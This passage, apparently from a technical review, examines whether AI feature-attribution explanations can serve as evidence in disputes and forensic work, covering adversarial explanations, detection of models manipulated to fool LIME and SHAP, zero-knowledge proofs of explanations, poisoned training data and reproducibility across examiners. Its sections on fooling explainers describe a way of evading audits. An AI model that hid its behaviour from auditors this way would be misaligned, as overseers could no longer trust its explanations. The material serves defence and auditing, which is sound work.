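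A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU at one of the system's lighter settings. The guarantee also allows departures from the committed computation below a public threshold, which is half by default. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. The proof doesn't establish that information from outside tools was true.

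Attestation would show the regulator that the updated assistant is not the one in the transcripts, but the regulator could test the old version only if the provider had kept it and allowed the testing.

### When the examined party supplies the explanation

Suppose the provider has kept the old model but won't let anyone else use it, and instead offers an attribution that identifies a document in the firm's store as the cause. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations produced after a decision are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. They were writing about people challenging automated decisions, such as a refused loan, but each step of their argument is also relevant to incidents.

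Bordt and colleagues begin by arguing that a bank that expects a customer to sue has a reason to prefer an explanation the customer cannot contest. A company also needs to find its own faults, and they accept that explanations are useful for debugging. They also note that a provider in a long relationship can have a reason to be honest, because false explanations erode trust in the provider. That incentive is weaker in a single dispute over a large loss, where the company's engineers may want the real cause but its lawyers may want an account that limits liability.

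The next premise, which an investigator would readily accept, is that an explanation must be correct to be useful, because nobody can successfully contest a decision using a false account of it.

Bordt and colleagues then argue that a complicated model has no unique correct explanation. They applied four methods to one prediction from a model of people's incomes. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals (changes to the input that would reverse the prediction) ranked capital gains highest. There was no neutral standard for choosing between them.

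Disagreement between attribution methods is less damaging if the methods measure different things. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both calculations are correct. Once the parties have fixed the method, baseline and settings, an exact calculation has one result. An investigator can also test something narrower, such as whether removing a particular document from the recorded prompt changes the model's advice, without fully explaining why the model gave that advice.

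Bordt and colleagues next argue that the provider usually makes those choices, which include the model itself. On one medical dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On a credit dataset, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations.

The obvious response is for both sides to agree on the procedure before anyone sees the results. An agreed baseline may still be somewhat arbitrary, but neither side can choose it for the answer it gives. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, found that selective disclosure can be hard to detect even when an auditor has the provider's full stated procedure. Ordinary variation between runs was often larger than the effect of the selection. They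 recommend fixed, reproducible procedures over trying to detect selection afterwards.

Finally, an examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that, with that access, she could test the model for the problem directly and ignore the explanation.

An examiner who sees only the decisions and explanations for a set of ordinary cases is in a much worse position, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) show in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour in a small region around one case, so checking it requires other cases in the same region. If the region covers a tenth of the range of each of 20 features, and cases are spread evenly, only one in $10^{20}$ will fall inside it. They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their result covers methods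 such as LIME but not Shapley values.

There are two good replies to the claim that explanations are redundant once an examiner can query the model. The first is that a truthful explanation can save many queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a feature can affect a model's decisions. The auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, but if the feature changes the decision in 1% of pairs, it takes about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one. For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the provider also returns the nearest counterfactual. The counterfactual changes every feature that has a nonzero weight in the model, so a feature that stays the same has no effect. This works only if the provider tells the truth, which Bordt and colleagues doubt.

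The second reply is that, after the silent update, the regulator can no longer query the model that gave the advice, and so cannot test it directly. An explanation computed and saved at the time might be the best remaining evidence of how that model behaved, if the regulator had a reason to believe the explanation.

The argument is therefore strongest against explanations that the provider computes and selects after an incident, and weaker against attribution that the examiner runs herself. Bordt and colleagues accept that her direct tests may resemble explanation methods, but they want her, not the provider, to design and run them. The flood-relief office's removal tests would meet that condition.

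### Checking how the model treats artificial inputs

Running the method herself doesn't fully protect the examiner, because a model's owner can make its explanations misleading. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed an early defence. It looks for anomalies in the model's answers to the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate:

1. Collect real cases and record the model's answers to them.
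2. To score any other input, find its nearest neighbours among those cases. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the typical distance to neighbours with the same answer as the input, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the typical distance to neighbours with a different answer.
3. Calculate the score

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}.$$

4. Score a second set of real cases and the artificial inputs from LIME or SHAP. Raise an alarm if the artificial inputs score much lower overall.

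If neighbours with the same answer are at a distance of 1 and the others at a distance of 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are reversed, the score is 0.25, which means the answer is unusual for that neighbourhood.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the defence on data about reoffending, credit and crime rates. For each explanation method they had three honest models and five manipulated ones. The gap between real and artificial inputs, which is roughly the difference between their average scores, was as follows:

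| Explanation method | Honest models | Manipulated models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

A threshold could separate the two groups perfectly, but with LIME it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, while SHAP left much more room for error. The researchers could find that threshold because they knew which models had been manipulated. An examiner has to choose one in advance, and three unmanipulated models are too few to establish how high the gap can go in such models.

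The researchers also built a filter that discards artificial inputs with unusual scores and generates new ones until there are enough for an explanation. On the reoffending data, one manipulation reduced the agreement between LIME's ranking and the features the model used from 0.31 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The filter restored the agreement to 0.31, and race reappeared among the most important features. However, the filter could not improve on LIME's original accuracy, which was modest.

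The main drawback is the number of queries required. Detection results became consistent only with more than about 1,000 artificial inputs, and the provider may charge for each query or notice the unusual traffic. The examiner also needs realistic cases for comparison, which can be hard to collect. Carmichael and Scheirer tested one type of manipulation on simple rule-based models and did not test the case where an owner uses the manipulation only occasionally.

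Simpler checks may not reliably detect misleading explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested whether standard measures of explanation quality score misleading LIME and SHAP explanations lower than correct ones. One measure scored them lower in some tests but failed to in another.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

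Instead of looking for signs of deception, the examiner can demand proof that the provider followed the agreed procedure. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Their system works as follows:

1. Before receiving any questions, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and to a random number. LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
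2. The customer sends an input with a second random number. The two numbers together determine LIME's artificial inputs, so neither side can choose them.
3. The provider returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the choice of artificial inputs, the committed model's answers to them and the fitting of LIME's simple model.
4. The customer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

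Fitting the simple model inside a proof would be slow, so the proof shows only that the provider's solution is close enough to the best one. Let $\ell(w)$ be the error, including LIME's penalty, of the provider's solution $w$, and let $w^*$ be the best possible solution. A related calculation, called the dual problem, gives a number $g$ that can never exceed $\ell(w^*)$. Therefore

$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \le \ell(w) - g.$$

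If $\ell(w)$ is 10.02 and $g$ is 10.00, the provider's solution is within 0.02 of the best, and the proof does not have to include a search for the best one.

With 300 artificial inputs, proofs for neural networks took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and were no larger than about 13 kilobytes. If every nearby input gets the same answer, the explanation is empty, so a more elaborate version first looks for the nearest input with a different answer and explains that one. Its proofs took almost five minutes to produce and 0.30 seconds to check.

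This is easily practical for the customer, and probably for a bank when decisions are contested. But the networks had fewer than 1,000 parameters, with at most 23 input features and two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Converting the networks' weights to a form the proof system could handle also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. The financial assistant's language model would have billions of parameters, and LIME would need its answers to hundreds of altered prompts. Song's figures suggest that proving even one answer from a much smaller language model takes several minutes.

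ExpProof would stop the provider from using one model for the advice and another for the explanation, or from changing LIME's settings after seeing the result. It would not show that LIME was the right method or that its explanation was faithful and stable, so Bordt and colleagues' objection that no unique explanation exists remains. If the provider chose the committed settings by itself, it chose them in its own interest. A regulator could reduce this problem by prescribing the settings.

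Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system offers no protection if the committed model is corrupt. They suggest adding a proof of training, which shows that a model resulted from running a stated training procedure on a committed dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Cryptographic certificates can still give false assurance about how a model behaves in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable and recommends test data independent of the model.

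In the financial case, a proof of training would not have prevented the harm. A model trained correctly on poisoned examples would pass, because the proof doesn't cover where the examples came from. But a commitment to the training data, made before the incident, would have stopped the provider from later presenting a clean dataset as the one it had used. If the provider then opened the commitment to the regulator, the data would still include the poisoned examples.

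## Would a second examiner get the same explanation?

Suppose the examiner does have the model. A company's intrusion detector has flagged a nighttime connection from an employee's computer, and the examiner reports that the alert was mainly due to the connection's duration and data rate. The employee's lawyer hires a second examiner, who analyzes the same files from scratch.

Even if the first examiner can repeat the scores, a second examiner may not be able to reproduce them, because the first may not have thought to record something the scores depend on.

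### A procedure for forensic reports

In July 2026, José Luis Vela and Carmen Pellicer described a procedure for reports of this kind in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Original evidence may contain personal data, so they trained their detector on synthetic records that imitated the original network recordings, which they kept as read-only files with hashes.

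Their main dataset was CICIDS2017, a public collection of about 2.8 million connections, some normal and some from attacks. The detector was an XGBoost model with 100 trees, at most six levels deep. They explained its alerts with TreeExplainer, a version of SHAP that computes exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees.

They measured detection on real traffic with the F1-macro score, which penalises both false alarms and missed attacks and has a maximum of 1:

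| Dataset | Features | Trained on real data | Trained on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

On Kitsune, the detector trained on synthetic data caught every attack, but only 22% of its alerts were correct. The researchers recommend training on synthetic data when a dataset has at least 30 numeric features, which is hard to reconcile with the poor result on UNSW-NB15, which has 45.

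*Explaining AI failures as evidence* includes only limited checks of its explanations. For three types of attack, the most important features matched in real and synthetic connections. The paper rates the stability of the explanations as "High" but reports no measurement of it, and it acknowledges that no practising examiner has tried the procedure.

A second examiner would struggle to rebuild the detector from the paper. The procedure logs parameters, hashes and timestamps, but the paper gives no random seeds or library versions, and the code was not yet public. The paper is also inconsistent about what generated the synthetic data. The methods section names CTGAN, a neural network, while the discussion of limitations refers to a Gaussian copula, a simpler statistical model, and suggests CTGAN as an alternative. An examiner who chose the wrong generator would train a different detector.

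Even with identical scores, two examiners could write different reports. Vela and Pellicer interpret a high score for connection duration in password-guessing and port-scanning attacks as a sign of persistent connections, although they describe the connections in both attacks as short. A high score shows that the duration contributed to the alert, but not whether it was long or short, so the report also needs to give the duration. They also suggest that a report describe a long, heavy transfer as consistent with data theft. But a nightly backup is also long and heavy, and their detector was trained only to separate attacks from normal traffic.

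### Running the same method twice

In *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) ran SHAP and LIME twice each to explain the same connections from a reduced version of CICIDS2017. SHAP gave identical scores and rankings both times, while LIME's changed every time. This instability is well known, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists it among LIME's five main weaknesses.

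LIME can also look perfectly repeatable. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in six of them LIME named the same top features on every run. The researchers then made LIME's altered connections obey the rules of network traffic. For example, a connection that doesn't use TCP can't have TCP flags. With this change, the average overlap between the lists of top features in those six combinations fell from 1 to 0.575.

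The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of five that share four features have an overlap of 0.67, and two that share three have an overlap of 0.43. The researchers changed the sampling and the rules together, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the drop. An examiner should therefore measure repeatability with the settings used in the case.

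SHAP is no longer perfectly repeatable when it has to sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, on credit and medical data. They ran it five times on each case, each time with the same model and input. Each run filled in missing features from 100 randomly chosen background rows.

For a neural network on a large credit dataset, two feature-attribution runs on the same case ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons, compared with 4.4% for the same type of network on a small credit dataset. Increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 on the large dataset reduced the share of comparisons with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Explanations of confident predictions were not always more stable than those of uncertain ones.

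### How many samples are enough?

Sampling can reverse a ranking, as in the vaccine warehouse's model, $f(a,b) = a + b + ab$. At $(2,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, the exact Shapley values are 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. Suppose a program estimates them by drawing orders at random. An order with $a$ first gives 2 to $a$ and 3 to $b$, while an order with $b$ first gives 4 to $a$ and 1 to $b$.

If $a$ comes first in a share $p$ of the draws, its average score is $4 - 2p$, and the average for $b$ is $1 + 2p$. The less important feature, $b$, therefore ranks first when $p$ is greater than 0.75. With $n$ draws, the probability of this is

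$$P(b \text{ ranks first}) = \sum_{k > 3n/4} \binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

| Orders drawn | Chance that $b$ ranks first | Standard error of each score | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 100 | About 1 in 11 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The gap between the scores is twice as uncertain as either score, because any error that raises $a$ lowers $b$ by the same amount. An examiner who treated the two errors as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.14 for the gap after 100 draws instead of 0.20. It is safer to calculate the gap within each draw and measure how much it varies.

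After 100 draws, a typical report could give the scores as 3.0 ± 0.2 and 2.0 ± 0.2, and the gap as 1.0 ± 0.4, using 95% intervals. If the interval for the gap includes zero, the report should leave the two features unranked. The examiner needs about $(2s/g)^2$ draws for the gap to be twice its standard error, where $g$ is the gap and $s$ is its standard deviation in a single draw. That is 16 draws here, but 1,600 if the gap were 0.1 with the same $s$.

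KernelSHAP samples groups of features instead of complete orders, and may sample background rows too. The simplest approach is to rerun it with different seeds and record the scores and ranks each time. Hwang and colleagues give an example of such a report for a loan applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. Four of the six features in it were:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
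|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

An examiner who relied on a single run could have named existing loans as the second most important reason for the rating, but another run ranked them eleventh. This applicant's results were unusually unstable. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

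Five runs are still too few for much confidence. A feature that ranks first in 80% of all possible runs has a 33% chance of ranking first in all five. More runs should be practical when there is only one alert to explain. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases once each on a single graphics processor, or just under ten seconds per case. At that speed, 100 runs on one case would take about 16 minutes.

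### A different computer or program

The second examiner will probably use a different computer. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and different generations of chips may split them differently. Reruns on one device usually match, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

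Software can also affect the arithmetic. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, determines which routines do the calculations. PyTorch and TensorFlow have settings for deterministic results, but these cover only some operations, according to *EigenAI* (2026).

The resulting differences are often too small to matter. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found no flipped outputs in 10,000 trials, although a standard model of random rounding errors had predicted some. Rounding is more likely to affect an explanation if two scores are almost equal or the model's output is close to the alarm threshold. With a language model, one different word can change everything that follows. If the parties need an exact match, *Verde* (2025) provides a library that keeps the order of operations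 the same on different hardware.

Two programs that nominally run the same method can differ much more. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared two implementations of integrated gradients on a network that detects a heart condition from electrocardiograms. The implementations gave noticeably different explanations for the same recording. A report that only names "integrated gradients" therefore doesn't give a second examiner enough information to reproduce the result.

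If the record lacks the trained model, the second examiner also has to train a new one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) warns that the new model's explanations may differ even where its predictions match. Anyone retraining should control the random starting weights, the order of the training data and any other random steps separately, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) advises, since a single general seed may not be enough. Unless the new detector is identical to the one that raised the alert, its explanations have the same weakness as the updated financial assistant's.

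### A different method

The second examiner may prefer another attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The disagreement can be worse on intrusion alerts. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network and dataset, the rankings were slightly opposed, with an average rank correlation of −0.137. But other methods can agree closely. DeepLIFT traces the difference from a reference input back through the network, and it had correlations above 0.9 with integrated gradients on three datasets when both used the same rule for choosing that reference. Much of the disagreement between methods may come from such choices, so agreement between two methods that share a reference is weak independent confirmation.

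Sarpong and Commey recommend several checks before anyone concludes that two methods really disagree. Both methods should explain the same output, such as the probability of an attack, and divide the input into the same features. The examiners should compare the baselines and how each method treats absent features, then use enough samples to make the approximation error small. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) adds a control, rerunning each method on an unchanged input to see how much its scores vary by chance. If two examiners' results differ by no more than this variation, the difference doesn't need another explanation.

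If the disagreement remains, the report should include both results and explain what each method measures. The lawyer can't discredit a SHAP result just by producing a LIME result with a different top feature, but the first examiner can't dismiss the LIME result just because SHAP is more repeatable.

### The same wrong answer every time

Repeating a calculation doesn't correct its errors. If the program estimates the Shapley values of $f$ from a single order and a fixed seed puts $a$ first, every rerun will score $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 3. These scores add up to the correct total of 5, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

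Integrated gradients can produce a repeatable error without random sampling. If a program approximates the integral with ten steps and uses the gradient at the start of each one, it will always score $a$ at 2.9 and $b$ at 1.9. In this case, checking the sum does reveal the error, because the scores add up to 4.8 instead of 5.

Hwang and colleagues found a larger example when they replaced the random background rows with 100 representative points from a clustering program. The explanations varied much less between runs. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from those computed with the full background data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. The scores may be correct for the slightly different baseline that the clustered points define, but they are a poor substitute for an explanation based on all the data.

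In their tests on intrusion data, Jemaa and colleagues also compared SHAP and LIME with a formal method, which uses logic to find a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. The average rank correlation with this method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. SHAP was no closer than LIME to the formal result, even though only SHAP had given exactly the same answer when run twice.

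*Explaining AI failures as evidence* goes too far in treating the formal result as the correct explanation. A prediction can have several minimal sets of features, and Shapley values measure something different. The formal method also gives every feature in the set the same rank, so a high correlation was unlikely. The comparison does show that SHAP's top features may not be enough to guarantee the alert.

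### Predicting the effect of a change

The lawyer may ask whether the detector would have rated the connection as less anomalous if it had carried slightly less data per second. The sign of that feature's attribution score can give the wrong answer, even when the score is exact.

Suppose two detectors use only the data rate, $x$. The first outputs $1.5x$. The second outputs $4x$ up to $x = 1$ and $5 - x$ above that. Both output 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, and 3 at the input, $x = 2$, so the data rate scores 3 in both cases. If the rate falls slightly from 2, the first detector's output falls, but the second's rises. The score alone is not enough to tell the two detectors apart.

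Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem has three main conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linear means that if the model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
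2. The baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range that the question is about.
3. The model could be any member of a rich family, which includes models that behave in either of the ways in question within that range and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input, such as rising or falling with the data rate. Let the rule's sensitivity be the rate at which it recognises falling models, and its specificity the rate at which it recognises rising ones, taking the worst case for each. The theorem states that

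$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So without further knowledge of the model, no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so attributions may still correctly predict the effect of a change in a particular model. For example, the scores are reliable for this purpose if the examiner knows that the model is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to it would matter at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

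The detector in the intrusion study doesn't strictly meet the third condition, because a tree model's output changes in steps instead of along straight lines. But anyone could approximate the two example detectors with small steps, and their scores would still be equal. So the examiner shouldn't rely on the scores to answer the lawyer's question about the intrusion study's detector either.

### Testing the change directly

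To answer the lawyer, the examiner can lower the data rate and run the detector again. Bilodeau and colleagues propose the same solution and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, and the examiner wants to know whether a feature has an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ when it increases by up to $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen values in that range, the test never reports an effect where none exists, and its sensitivity is

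$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply if the examiner has to vary several features together. For ten features, the researchers estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

The formula doesn't apply to a tree model, whose output can jump, but an examiner with the model file can find exactly how the output depends on the data rate when the other features stay fixed. A tree that is six levels deep has at most 63 splits, so 100 trees have at most 6,300. Even if every split used the data rate, they would divide its range into at most 6,301 intervals, and the output is constant within each one. The examiner would therefore need to test only one value from each interval.

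However, keeping the other features fixed may create an impossible connection. The data rate is the amount of data divided by the duration, so it can't fall unless one of them changes. A realistic test would reduce the amount of data, recalculate every feature that depends on it, and then run the detector. El-Mahmoud and colleagues recommend writing such rules down so that others can check them. They also prove that if two models respond identically to every query that obeys the rules, a method that sends only such queries will give both the same explanation. A method that breaks the rules may give different explanations because the models handle impossible traffic differently.

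### What the second examiner needs

For the intrusion alert, the first examiner should preserve the following:

| Item | Why the second examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| The original network recording and the program that extracted the features | To check that the duration and data rate are correct |
| The model file and the code that prepares its inputs, with hashes | To avoid explaining a retrained or altered model |
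| The exact output that the scores explain | Because scores for a probability differ from scores for its log-odds |
| The attribution method, the treatment of absent features, any feature groups and the baseline rows themselves | Because the same description may produce different rows |
| The number of samples, every random seed and the combinations sampled | Because a seed may not control all the randomness |
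| The versions of the libraries and drivers, the chip model and any deterministic settings | To rule out differences in software and rounding |
| The results of every run and every method tried | To see whether the report gives only the most convenient result |
| The inputs and outputs of each intervention test | To repeat the tests without any attribution software |

Saving the sampled feature combinations guards against a problem that Hwang and colleagues encountered. In one setting, the seed they gave KernelSHAP for sampling those combinations had no effect. An examiner who recorded that seed would have mistakenly believed the run was reproducible.

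The parties should also decide in advance what counts as the same explanation. Exact attribution values for a tree model should match except for rounding. If the values are estimated by sampling, each examiner could report an interval for the difference between the top two features' values. The parties could agree to accept the ranking only if both intervals exclude zero and favour the same feature.

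The first examiner can test the record by giving it to a colleague who hasn't worked on the case and uses a different computer. If the colleague has to ask which baseline to use, the record is incomplete. Vela and Pellicer propose a trial in which certified examiners apply their procedure to staged incidents. That trial could include the same test, with two examiners working separately from one record and then comparing their scores and conclusions.

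## Can explanations of different cases be compared?

Once two examiners agree on an intrusion alert, they may want to know whether it is related to others. Ten alerts with similar attributions may have one cause, and a solved alert can serve as a reference for a new one.

In *GEE*, Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2019) tried both uses on an internet provider's traffic records. They grouped unlabelled anomalies by their attributions so that analysts could study similar ones together. They also averaged the attributions of known attacks into "fingerprints" and used these to look for the same attacks on other days. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) proposed a library of SHAP signatures for adversarial inputs, which its owners would have to update whenever a new attack appeared.

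These comparisons are meaningful only if the baseline, the definitions of the features, the output scale and the model version stay the same.

### One input, two baselines

The vaccine warehouse's model, $f(a,b) = a + b + ab$, gave 5 when the thermometer read 2 above normal and the door had been open for 1. Suppose the thermometer had already read 2 before anyone opened the door. An investigator could choose normal operation, $(0,0)$, as the baseline, or the state just before the door opened, $(2,0)$. With a baseline of $(r,s)$, the Shapley values are

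$$\phi_a = (a-r)\left(1+\frac{b+s}{2}\right), \qquad \phi_b = (b-s)\left(1+\frac{a+r}{2}\right).$$

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Thermometer | Door | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 3 | 2 | Why 5 instead of 0, as in normal operation? |
| $(2,0)$ | 2 | 0 | 3 | Why 5 instead of 2, as before the door opened? |

Both answers are correct. But if one report used the first baseline and another used the second, a reader might blame the thermometer for one incident and the door for the other, even though the incidents were identical.

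In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) interpret attributions as comparisons between an input and a chosen set of reference inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that the usual reference, the model's average output, may not correspond to any possible case.

According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely have a neutral baseline, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person of average height and weight is compared with a baseline of the average person, and both features score zero even if the model relies heavily on them.

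Choosing a baseline to suit each person can also make it hard to compare cases. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline that matches the applicant on everything they cannot change, such as age. Age then gets an attribution of zero for every applicant, so an investigator comparing these explanations would find no sign of age discrimination even if the model discriminated by age.

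*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that nobody can usefully interpret Shapley values without access to the background data. To recalculate an old case's scores with a new baseline, the investigator needs those data, the model and the input.

If two warehouses have different normal temperatures, a shared baseline includes that difference in the scores, while each site's own baseline removes it. Either choice can be reasonable if the investigator uses the same approach for every case. A baseline that follows each case too closely removes almost everything from the scores. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), a baseline distribution centred on the case itself gave nonzero scores only for functions that were strongly nonlinear or symmetrical around that point.

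### Features, scale and model version

The scores in the water-plant experiments depended heavily on how a feature was defined. Franco de la Peña and colleagues also compared scores for whole stages of the plant. In one comparison, stage 3 received 70.8% of the total when they grouped the readings before calculating the scores, and 39.4% when they calculated separate scores and then added them up. An investigator who mistook these for figures from two attacks might conclude that stage 3 had played a larger part in one of them.

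The output scale can mislead in a similar way. Many classifiers can report either a probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A contribution of 1 on the log-odds scale raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. Two features with equal scores on one scale can therefore have very different scores on the other.

Even models trained on the same data can produce different patterns of SHAP values. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) trained three classifiers on simulated data in which one class had two known subgroups. All three models' SHAP values separated the subgroups, but the neural network's separated them most cleanly.

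The 2019 library of signatures is especially sensitive to the model version because it scores the neurons in a late layer instead of the original inputs. Retraining can change what each neuron responds to, so the owners would probably have to recalculate every signature after an update.

### What happens when ages become ranges

Suppose one office records a person's exact age and another records only an age range. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Parv Patel tested how much such a difference affects SHAP and LIME. He used one dataset, UCI Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census. He trained a random forest of 200 decision trees on data from 32,561 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then froze the model.

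Patel divided ages into three, five or ten ranges, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its range. With three ranges of equal width, every age under about 41 became 29.2. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every setting, producing 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations.

Patel also reran both methods on the original ages with different seeds. The typical change between these runs is the seed-noise floor. The table gives the median change in the age score as a multiple of this floor, along with the median rank correlation between the explanations before and after grouping:

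| Age ranges | SHAP change | LIME change | SHAP rank correlation | LIME rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
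| Original ages, different seeds | 1 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.944 |

SHAP's age scores changed by more than the noise floor in all six settings, LIME's in only two. The rankings hardly changed. SHAP's rank correlation fell below its floor in four settings, by at most 0.018, and LIME's never did. For both methods, the typical explanation kept the same top three features.

These medians slightly understate how much the rankings changed. When Patel grouped age into three ranges of equal width, its rank changed by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME. The comparison with the floor is also somewhat uneven, because Patel used the same seeds before and after grouping but different seeds to measure the floor. LIME's low multiples therefore show that grouping had less effect than rerunning the method with different seeds, but they don't rule out an effect.

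An investigator who looked only at predictions could have missed the change. Grouping changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But in every setting, at least 45% of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed by an amount larger than 95% of the changes between seeds.

Some of the change was legitimate, because a 40-year-old whom the model treats as 29.2 is a different input. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping ages this way is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged model with rounded ages in both the input and the background data. For comparing cases, the size of the change matters more than its source. Grouping ages into three ranges of equal width typically changed age's share of the total attribution by about five percentage points, so a difference of that size between the two offices' cases could come entirely from how they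 recorded age.

Patel also trained a second forest on grouped ages. It was almost as accurate as the first, but age's share changed about twice as much as when he grouped ages into five ranges for the frozen model. This larger change combines the effects of the new model and the new ranges.

The results cover one feature and one type of model, so the exact figures won't carry over to other cases. By default, LIME divides continuous features into four ranges, a setting Patel had to turn off. An investigator should check that setting before comparing two LIME reports.

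### Ranks, shares and distances

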